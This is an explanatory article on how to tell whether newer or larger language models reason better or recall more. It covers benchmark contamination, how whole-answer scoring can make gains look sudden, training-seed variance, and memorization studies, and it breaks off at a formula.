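# Do newer language models reason better or remember more? How to compare models across sizes and generations

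## What a higher score can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next, adds one of them and repeats. Companies release these models in generations (OpenAI's GPT-4, then GPT-5) and usually publish test scores with each release. The new model beats the old one on most of the tests. The scores are rarely in doubt, but they are hard to interpret because a model can get a question right either by working it out or by reproducing an answer from its training text, and both earn the same mark.

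This affects many published results. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported for their own models on 52 tests. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024, so models had reached 80% on nearly all the older tests. Deveci and Ataman consider it generally unknown whether better models or leaked questions contributed more to these high scores.

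### How models learn and how tests score them

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers have the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text. They adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next word more probable. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that nobody has to label the text, because the next word is already there to serve as the right answer. "Scale" usually means the size of a model and of its training, which researchers measure in parameters, training data or computing operations.

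Post-training is any training after that first pass. For models sold as "reasoning models", much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful output, on problems whose answers a program can check. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model. The model makes several attempts at a question, each time producing intermediate steps and then a final answer. A program checks only the final answers, and training then makes the attempts with correct answers more probable. The intermediate steps are called a chain of thought, and the amount of text or computation a model may use before answering is its thinking budget. This method only works if the model already gets the question right sometimes, because otherwise there is no success to reward.

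A benchmark compares models by scoring their answers to a fixed set of questions. The format is popular because every model gets the same test and anyone can rerun it cheaply. Its weakness, as Chollet (2019) pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, is that it doesn't restrict how a system achieves its score. Nobody is born knowing chess, so playing it well is decent evidence of a person's general ability to learn. But a machine's developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's word, by giving it as much built-in knowledge and as many examples as the game requires.

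### From recall to reasoning

Recall means answering by retrieving a solution, or a close match to one, from the training data. Reasoning means reaching an answer by combining steps or rules in a way that also works on cases unlike those in training. These are the ends of a range, and addition is a convenient example for showing what lies between them.

The sum 23 + 37 surely appears on many web pages, so a model could produce 60 from memory, as it does the capital of France. The sum 4,827 + 3,695 appears on few pages or none. To get 8,522, the model needs some procedure for adding columns and carrying, although its training text is full of worked examples of that procedure. In base nine, the right-hand column counts ones and the next column counts nines. To add 23 + 37 in that base, three and seven make ten, which is one nine and one left over, so the right-hand digit is 1, a 1 carries,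 and the answer is 61. A model that relies on the familiar sum will answer 60. Mitchell (2024), in *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, sets roughly this standard for reasoning: someone who can reason about addition, and who learns about other number bases, can quickly learn to add in any of them.

A correct answer alone does not show where on this range the model was working. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares the problem to the old job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. A good answer may have shown analytical ability when the question was new, but now it mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. The same doubt applies to puzzles designed to resist preparation, because a model can fill in a visual puzzle correctly without having found the intended rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence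 in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) therefore compares the rules that three reasoning models and human solvers used, as well as their answers.

A model's errors are often more informative than its score. Mitchell describes an experiment by Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With worked steps in the prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.0 was fairly accurate on very small and very large shifts (25 steps forward is the same as one step back) and less accurate in between. Step-by-step work with some chance of a slip at each step would produce this pattern. But accuracy also rose at a shift of 13, which is no easier than 12 and far more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. This one model therefore showed signs of both reasoning and recall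 on this one task.

All reasoning involves some recall. A person adding in base nine remembers what carrying is and what three and seven make. Kambhampati divides planning in the same way, into knowing the available actions and their effects and assembling that knowledge into a plan that works. Language models learn the knowledge and how to use it from the same text at the same time. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tries to partly separate the two by training models on abstract, structured data before they meet ordinary language. When comparing two models, it is useful to ask how closely the remembered material matches the test item. Items are familiar if the training data probably held many close matches, and unfamiliar if it probably held few.

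### Four explanations for a gain

Suppose an older model scores 40% on a benchmark and its successor 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points.

A newer model may score higher because its training data contained the questions. Researchers call this contamination, and it is more likely in newer models because a benchmark released between two models' training cutoffs (the dates when their training data ends) can have leaked only into the newer model's data. A semantic duplicate, which poses the same problem in different words, can also raise a score.

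A higher score can also mean that the successor had more practice at that kind of test. This can happen even when the test questions are secret, as with Chollet's own benchmark, ARC. Each ARC task gives a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Official scores come from tasks that the organizers keep off the public internet. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that presented the grids as bare integers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's chain of thought still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC's colour code does. They conclude that ARC material is well represented in the model, but they cannot tell whether Google put it there on purpose or how much it helped.

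The successor may also reason better, in the sense that it combines steps more reliably on cases unlike its training.

Finally, the model may have had longer to work on each problem. Chollet and colleagues checked a program by the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro draft, test and revise its solutions. On ARC's second edition, the program raised the same model's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The settings used to run the model can also affect its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning during a puzzle game.

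Each explanation predicts something different about the 20 points:

| Explanation | New questions of the same kind | Questions of an unfamiliar kind | Original questions, same thinking budget for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data held the questions | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain stays |
| More practice at this kind of test | Gain mostly stays | Gain shrinks or disappears | Gain stays |
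| Better reasoning | Gain stays | Much of the gain stays | Gain stays |
| Longer to think | Gain stays if the extra time does | Gain may stay if the extra time does | Gain shrinks or disappears |

The table shows the gain, which is the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. When a model's score drops on a fresh benchmark, the cause may be harder questions or contamination, and Deveci and Ataman could not separate the two in the drops they saw. If both models take the fresh test, its difficulty affects both scores.

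The budget column also needs care. If a gain vanishes when both models must answer at once, the newer model needed its thinking time, but the older one might not have been able to use that time. Giving both models the same generous budget is a more informative test. Several explanations also tend to apply to a real release, since a new generation often differs from the last in size, data, post-training and thinking time together.

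### Where researchers disagree

Some people argue that models do reason, and that they reason better with more scale and training. Mitchell recalls that when models first did well on grade-school word problems, many people took it as proof of "emergent" reasoning. Emergent abilities are ones that larger models have, smaller models lack, and extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted, though other researchers dispute that such jumps are real. The argument now rests more on post-training and on results. After OpenAI's model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, the company's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would" (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends a related philosophical view, that a good enough imitation of reasoning counts as reasoning.

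Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, has long held the opposing view. He says models do "approximate retrieval", rebuilding likely continuations word by word from a vast memory without looking anything up exactly. On this account, a newer model may score higher because it retrieves from a larger corpus. His group tested the idea with Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about restacking blocks into a given order. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems in early tests. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions but kept the logic the same, its performance fell sharply, while ordinary planning software still solved the problems easily.

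Later models complicate the picture. In the 2025 results of Kambhampati and colleagues, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% and 52.8%. Memory of the usual wording can hardly explain how it solved half of the disguised problems. But 45 points is a very large gap between two sets of logically identical problems, and o1-preview also produced a long run of intermediate text before it answered, so the two models differed in thinking time as well as in other ways. Kambhampati and colleagues describe post-training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". In their account, a checker outside the model picks out the good solutions, and training turns them into good first guesses. In July 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the models work "somewhere in the middle" between pattern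 matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching.

Chollet reaches a similar doubt with a different argument. He separates skill at a task from generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and he divides generalization into levels. Local generalization covers new cases of a known task, such as the four-digit sum. Broad generalization covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the system's developers did not foresee. Extreme generalization covers new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2026 he and his colleagues granted that reasoning systems show "non-zero fluid intelligence" but held that, unlike human reasoning, these systems' reasoning remains tied to what the underlying model knows.

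Chollet's forecasts have held up less well than his distinctions. He told Fast Company Middle East that models did poorly on the video games in ARC's third edition, which come without instructions, because they rely on memorization and retrieval. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on those games with a special test set-up, and the best competition entry on the second edition had reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. As with the table above, the question is how much of these scores came from practice.

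A third group of findings suggests that models learn reusable procedures from text, which is neither plain retrieval nor reasoning from scratch. The main study is by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and the same pre-training data, and asked which documents in that data had pushed the models towards their answers. Removing each document and retraining would settle the matter but would cost far too much, so they estimated the effect with a formula from statistics:

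influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) for its prediction error on document x, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the overall training error. The term −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ) approximates how the parameters would shift if training gave x a little more weight, and ∇f(θ) converts that shift into a change in f, the log-probability of the model's answer. As a check, the researchers deleted influential documents from a smaller set of fine-tuning data and retrained, and accuracy fell by more than when they deleted documents at random.

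They ranked 5 million documents in this way for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and simple equations. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Instead, documents showing the method for computing a slope, in code or mathematics, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed, while the models drew on separate documents for most factual questions.

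The 5 million documents are a small part of the pre-training data, so the search would have missed the ones that matter for reasoning if they are rare. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, and the models had made little use of them. They also chose only tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and they left out post-training. The finding is therefore fairly convincing evidence that a model can use learned procedures on easy mathematics, but, as they say themselves, it does not rule out retrieval on any particular benchmark. In *Programming by Backprop*, a follow-up that Ruis co-wrote, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on written instructions without demonstrations. The models could then carry out the instructions, though less reliably than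 when the instructions were in the prompt.

In the addition example, this means such a model can reliably do the four-digit sum. It doesn't show that the model can add in base nine, because the shared influence that Ruis and colleagues found was mostly limited to problems of the same type.

### Why forecasters care

People who forecast the effects of AI want to know what a higher test score implies for work that no test covers. If the score rose because the model remembers more, the gain should shrink on tasks with little training data, such as using a new laboratory technique or a company's private software. Much of the gain should carry over to those tasks if the model reasons better.

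Gains from practice and gains from longer thinking each suggest a different forecast. Chollet and colleagues argue that current methods can reliably automate a field if the pre-training data covers it well and a program or an experiment can check the results. Gathering the knowledge and building the checkers costs money, so on their account progress spreads field by field, roughly in the order that people find it worth paying for. Gains from longer thinking reach only users who will pay for the time, though more users would pay if prices fell.

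There is some direct evidence of carry-over in programming. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on invented algorithms written only in Python could also use those algorithms in programming languages left out of the fine-tuning. Pre-training presumably included those languages, so only the algorithms were new. A field with little text of any kind would be a harder case.

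## Are sudden gains real or made by the scoring?

Most benchmarks give full credit for a completely correct answer and none for an almost correct one. This rule is usually sensible, but it affects how large a gain looks and how sudden it seems. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether it also produced the well-known finding that some abilities appear all at once when a model becomes large enough.

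### The claim that abilities emerge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the usual claim about sudden gains. It defines emergent abilities as those that appear unpredictably in larger models. When scores for such an ability are plotted against scale, they stay at the level of random guessing up to some point and then rise well above it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic as one example of a sudden gain. Models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. The questions come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests by several hundred researchers. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, and the score jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²²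 computing operations. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. Only the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, could handle sums with four or five digits.

If sudden gains are real, flat scores as models grow are only weak evidence that more scale won't help. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the design changes they had suggested. The claim that gains can be sudden also interested people who work on AI safety, because it implies that dangerous abilities could appear without warning.

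Wei and colleagues thought the thresholds could change. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) scored close to chance, possibly because PaLM had better training data. The size needed for arithmetic has since fallen a long way. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that a LLaMA 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 100% on simple addition and subtraction.

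They also doubted the scoring. On six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped suddenly at larger model sizes, the smaller models were already giving the correct answers more probability as size increased, even though their scores stayed flat.

### How whole-answer scoring can create a jump

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford University, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this doubt into a mathematical argument. It starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or in arithmetic a digit or a few digits. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Within a family of models, average loss falls smoothly as size increases, roughly as a power law. With N for the number of parameters,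 and c and α for constants (α is negative):

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

The chance of getting a single token right is then p = exp(−loss), which also rises smoothly. Now suppose the correct answer has L tokens and the benchmark gives a mark only if all of them are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent of each other:

share of whole answers right ≈ p^L

The average number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of 20 tokens, the two scores look like this:

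| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

An evaluator who counts wrong tokens sees steady improvement, while one who counts perfect answers sees almost none at first and then a steep rise. The steep rise may only mean that the model is doing the same thing more reliably.

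Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. One wrong carry in a long sum can spoil several digits. When mistakes are clustered in fewer answers like this, the share of perfect answers is higher than p^L. So the formula explains the general shape of the curve but shouldn't be expected to give exact scores.

Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that gets 1% of answers right will still score zero on a 50-question test about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power 50). Large gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is about 26 times the size of the next largest, so a steady improvement between them would look sudden.

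Multiple-choice tests don't require long answers, but their scoring also has a threshold. The model gets the mark only if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. When four options are all near 25%, a tiny shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

The calculation also matters when an evaluator compares gains on two tests to separate recall from reasoning. Suppose a new model raises p from 0.80 to 0.90 on both an old benchmark with 5-token answers and a fresh one with 20-token answers. The score rises from 33% to 59% on the old benchmark, a gain of 26 points, and from 1% to 12% on the fresh one, a gain of 11. The gains differ only because the answers differ in length, but an evaluator who overlooked this could easily conclude that more than half of the gain on the old benchmark came from memory.

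### What happened when the score changed

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their argument on GPT-3 models, which they had multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this score, the models improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. The smooth improvement on the same outputs is strong evidence that the scoring made these particular jumps.

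For BIG-Bench, they mostly had to work from published scores. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of jumps. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in Wei's hand-compiled list. One gives credit for an exactly matching answer, and the other for the right multiple-choice option. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-3 test, since a metric used by many tasks will have more jumps of any kind. LaMDA's outputs were available, so they could change the metric directly. When they replaced the multiple-choice metric with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

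Schaeffer and colleagues even produced sudden gains on purpose. Small image-recognition networks get gradually better at reading handwritten digits as they grow. When the researchers gave credit only for reading every digit in a set correctly, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that researchers' choices created some of the jumps in earlier work. It says explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities, so its conclusion is narrower than the word "mirage" suggests.

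According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei has argued against partial credit for abilities like arithmetic because only the right answer matters. The article illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. Token edit distance doesn't quite capture that intuition. If each digit is a token, 376 and 978 score equally because each has one wrong digit, although 978 is off by 600.

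Both sides have a point, because scores for whole answers and scores for their parts measure different things. Someone using a model for bookkeeping needs to know how often the whole answer is right, but someone studying what changed between two models should also look at the parts. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports how often models got the first 15 significant digits of a calculation right. On multiplication, GPT-5 scored 14.2% with its reasoning set to minimal and 97.8% with it set to maximal. If every digit were equally hard and mistakes were independent, these scores would correspond to about 88% and 99.85% per digit. The 84-point gap is real for anyone who needs the product, but a difference of 12 points per digit could be enough to produce it.

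Quanta Magazine also quotes the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who objects that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. Li says the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense.

### Jumps that remain on smooth scores

Scoring doesn't fully explain sudden gains, because some jumps remain when researchers use a smooth score, one that can register small improvements.

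The most detailed evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pre-training loss instead of size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can predict text as well as a larger one trained on less. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, testing them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. They used the same mixture of English and Chinese text and the same 12 tests for every model.

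Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. (At a loss of 2.2, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%.) These four were MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

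Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. That score also stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but probably only because the models became less confident in wrong guesses. Guessing blindly, with 25% on each of the four options, gives a Brier score of (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models did no better than that before the threshold. A smooth score can therefore improve before the model has learned anything about the answers, so the earlier improvement is not good evidence for Schaeffer and colleagues' view.

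This result has two limits. Du and colleagues checked smooth scores only on the two multiple-choice exams, so whole-answer scoring could still explain the threshold on GSM8K, the test closest to reasoning. The value 2.2 also applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so an evaluator can't use it to compare models from different companies.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also saw a jump on MMLU and on a test of common sense, even when they scored models by probability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Small-Scale Experiments* and conclude that well-chosen metrics make results more regular but don't remove all the irregularity. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

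### The role of chance in training

Most of these graphs show one model at each size. But training involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the training examples come in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can end up with different abilities.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to see how much this matters. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote the answers backwards and had hints marking each digit's position, both of which are known to help. The researchers did 200 runs at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed.

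Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 20%. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly increased gradually, even though the most common result jumped from failure to success. The exception was that highly successful runs appeared abruptly once models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead. Smaller models seem unable to do the task. But this minimum was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one model per size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

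To check whether exact scoring had created the two groups of runs, Zhao and colleagues scored each run by the model's highest loss on any single token of the answer. This score is smooth, but like exact scoring it depends on the weakest part of the answer. The runs still fell into two groups.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so for a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the models scored close to zero. At 10% MMLU, some still scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20% MMLU, all of them scored around 25% or better. A version with 1.5 billion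 parameters reached that score in every run with only 10% MMLU.

These results are a reason to trust single comparisons less. Suppose 30% of training runs at one size would produce a model with some ability, and 70% would at a larger size. If a company trains one model of each size, there is a 49% chance that only the larger one has the ability (0.7 × 0.7), which would look like emergence. There is a 42% chance that the two models come out the same, and a 9% chance that only the smaller one has it. Outsiders rarely see more than one run of a commercial model, so they can't tell how much of a jump was luck.

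In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used checkpoints, or copies saved throughout training, of Pythia models in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers, which only requires copying from earlier in the prompt. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs. The probability of the correct token, a smooth score, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

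They suspected the attention heads, the parts of the model that determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token. To test this, they compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. They ran the later checkpoint on a question and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the earlier checkpoint on the same question with one head forced to use its later pattern and everything else unchanged, a technique called patching. After trying each head in turn, they patched the 16 that had most raised the probability of the right answer at the same time. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. One of the 16 heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and another had learned to find the part of the string to copy.

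Because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on that question, some improvement was to be expected, but its size suggests that the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed for the task except attention to the right parts of the input. Experiments with artificial tasks support this. In one, a model that had made no progress in 10,000 training steps began learning almost immediately once the researchers pushed its attention towards the correct pattern.

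All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary, so Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more complex abilities arise in the same way. They also found that accuracy on different questions from the same task jumped at different times. Although whole-answer scoring can make gradual learning look sudden, averaging over many questions can hide sudden gains, because the average can rise smoothly even when the model goes suddenly from wrong to right on each question.

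### Predicting a jump

Before a jump, scores are flat, so there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues found a way around this by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models had the same kind of curve as ordinary ones, flat at first and then rising, but the rise began in weaker models. The more examples the researchers used, the earlier it began. (Training every model on the test task can also make a supposed case of emergence fade.)

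Like Du and colleagues, they used pre-training loss as the measure of scale. They described the curve with two straight lines that meet at a bend:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. With D for the number of fine-tuning examples, the bend moves according to

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

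where k, a and C are constants that the researchers estimated from many fine-tuning runs. Finally they set D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. This gives a prediction of where the bend will be for a model without any fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the method on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on four benchmarks that included MMLU and GSM8K. Using only models that still scored no better than guessing, they predicted the loss at the bend to within 0.1 on all four benchmarks. A difference of 0.1 changes the probability of a typical token by about a tenth. In the best cases, the prediction worked with models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach the bend.

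A factor of four is useful for a company planning its next training run, but it isn't very far ahead. According to figures in Wei and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computation as the 13-billion-parameter version, so this method might not have covered that step. Snell and colleagues also knew where the bends were, since stronger OpenLLaMA models already existed. The method needs at least a few hundred examples of the task, so it can only predict abilities that someone has thought to test for. That makes it less helpful for predicting the dangerous surprises that made people worry about emergence.

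### Sudden gains and reasoning

A model's score can jump because it has learned the answer format, not because it has stopped memorizing and started to understand. In the Qwen experiment, the models near 0% on MMLU scored well below the 25% expected from guessing because they had not learned to reply with one of the options. Once they had, they reached 25%, without necessarily knowing any more about law or chemistry. Answer format probably doesn't explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, though, because their models improved smoothly from the start on a reading-comprehension test with a similar multiple-choice format.

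High accuracy doesn't settle the question either. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examines how Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model adds two numbers. The researchers chose addition because they expected a model that does it well to have learned general rules, but they found that this one had not.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit both the rule of English grammar, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a shortcut based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "The dog that can bark is sleeping", which the shortcut turns into "Can the dog that bark is sleeping?" On test sentences of this kind, most of the six-layer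 models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Both groups had learned a rule and applied it consistently, but the training questions could not have shown which one.

Reasoning can also improve gradually. For example, a model might add long numbers column by column and make a mistake in one column out of ten, while its successor makes a mistake in one out of fifty. Both use a procedure that works for sums they have never seen, but the successor makes fewer errors in applying it. Counting wrong digits would show a modest, steady gain. But if an answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, accuracy on 20-digit answers would jump from 12% to 67%.

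## Matching the models by size, age and practice for the test

Comparing larger models with smaller ones is different from comparing newer models with older ones, although a company's newest model is often also its largest. Meta released Llama 2, which has a version with 70 billion parameters, in July 2023. Llama 3, which has a version with 8 billion, followed nine months later. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that these two versions perform about equally well, even though the older one is almost nine times the size.

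Part of the explanation is training computation, which researchers usually estimate with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the small Llama 3 on 15 trillion. That gives about 8.4 × 10²³ operations for the older model and 7.2 × 10²³ for the newer one, so the two are fairly well matched in computation, though they differ in most other ways.

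An evaluator comparing models by size needs two from the same generation, preferably trained on the same text with the same method. Even then, the larger model gets more computation because it needs more to process each token. Comparing models by age usually leaves many more differences uncontrolled.

### What changes between generations

At least five things can change from one generation to the next. How much outsiders can find out depends mainly on whether the developer publishes the model's parameters:

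| What can change | Models with published parameters | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Known | Usually secret |
| Training data | Amount often known, contents rarely | Usually secret |
| Training method | Partly described in technical reports | Mostly secret |
| Post-training | Partly described, and sometimes avoidable by testing the version from before it | Mostly secret |
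| Thinking budget | Evaluator can set it | Evaluator can often choose a setting and see the cost |

The thinking budget is the easiest of these to match. It matters because raising it changes the measured capability, as the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* shows.

Even invited outsiders can't tell the public much about the rest. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

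### What larger models gain

The cleanest comparisons by size use models built for research. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used these models to measure how much text each size memorizes word for word. They gave a model 32 tokens from a training passage and let it continue with the most probable token each time. They counted the passage as memorized if the next 32 tokens all matched the original.

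They then compared each smaller model with the largest. The 12-billion model had memorized 95.6% of the passages that the 70-million model had, but these made up only 19.7% of its own total. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the largest model had memorized about 4.9 times as many passages. The last column of this table gives the same calculation for other sizes:

| Smaller model | Share of its passages that the 12-billion model also memorized | Share of the 12-billion model's passages that it had memorized | Passages memorized by the 12-billion model for each one of its own |
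|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 96% | 20% | 4.9 |
| 410 million | 94% | 40% | 2.3 |
| 1.4 billion | 93% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 6.9 billion | 88% | 80% | 1.1 |

Two models trained on the same text can still memorize different amounts of it. If that text included a benchmark's questions and answers, the larger model could score higher just by remembering more of them. Memorization grew much more slowly than model size, though, with a model that had 170 times the parameters memorizing about five times as many passages. It also increased with longer training. By the end, the largest model had memorized about 1.8 times as many passages from the first sixth of its data as it had when it finished that sixth.

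Word-for-word copying is a rough measure of recall. It misses solutions that the model remembers in different words. It also includes passages, such as numbered lists, that a capable model could continue without having memorized them.

Larger models also learn more rules. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests whether size helps a model learn a task that rarely appears in its training text. The researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and mixed in invented tasks. They gave 100 randomly chosen tokens a hidden order. One task was to compare two of the tokens, and another was to add them as if they were numbers on a clock face. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs. The models trained on half of the pairs and were tested on the other half, so a model that only memorized pairs would fail.

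Huang and colleagues varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples in every batch (the group of texts processed in one training step) to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies too low for smaller ones, and they got both the training pairs and the unseen pairs right.

The proposed explanation starts from a simplified network that has room for only a fixed number of features. How useful a feature is depends on how common its task is:

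utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature for that task

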